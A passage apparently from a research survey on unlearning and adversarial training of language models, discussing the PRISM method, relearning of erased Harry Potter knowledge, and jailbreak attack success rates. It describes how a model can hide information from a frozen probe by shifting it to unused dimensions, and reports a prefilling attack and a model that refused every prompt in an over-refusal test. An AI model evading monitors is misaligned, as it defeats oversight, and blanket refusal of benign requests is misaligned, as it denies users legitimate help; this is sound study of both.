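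Neither part is an adversary like those in the earlier games, because the worst-case shift comes from a formula and the frozen probe cannot adapt when the model changes its vectors. The model could therefore get the desired output from the probe by moving information to parts of the vectors that the probe does not use. Yan and colleagues report that the vectors ended up further on the harmless side of a probe's boundary, but testing whether the two kinds of text had become inseparable would require training a new probe.

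They also tested whether the forgotten material returned. After making a model forget the Harry Potter books, they trained it again on a sample of the text. The table shows how much it could then recite word for word and how well it answered questions about the books. On both measures, lower scores mean more forgetting. NPO is an earlier method that penalises the model for assigning high probability to unwanted text. Task Vector had removed almost nothing, so its scores indicate what a model that still knows the books can do.

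| Method | Recitation, 50 steps | Recitation, 100 steps | Questions, 50 steps | Questions, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.7 | 6.8 | 0.3 | 33.0 |
| NPO | 3.2 | 20.6 | 0.3 | 34.1 |
| Task Vector | 99.2 | 99.2 | 33.5 | 34.3 |

PRISM made it harder to restore the exact text, but knowledge of the books was essentially back after 100 steps. One would expect such a quick return if unlearning had suppressed the answers but left the underlying representations largely intact, as in Luo and colleagues' experiments. The probe helped somewhat, since without it the scores after 100 steps were 11.1 for recitation and 41.0 for questions.

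PRISM also had mixed results against prompts designed to get around safety training. On Llama 2 7B, it reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 17.8% to zero, but when attackers supplied the first 15 tokens of the answer, the success rate fell only from 38.2% to 29.3%. The model also refused every prompt in a test for excessive refusals, compared with 87.8% before.

None of these experiments trained a language model with billions of parameters against an adversary that kept learning, then checked the result with new probes. The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model shows that knowledge can be confined at that size without an adversary. The experiments did not test whether adversarial training could remove an attribute from a model that large, or would only hide it from the adversary, as happened in the small encoders.
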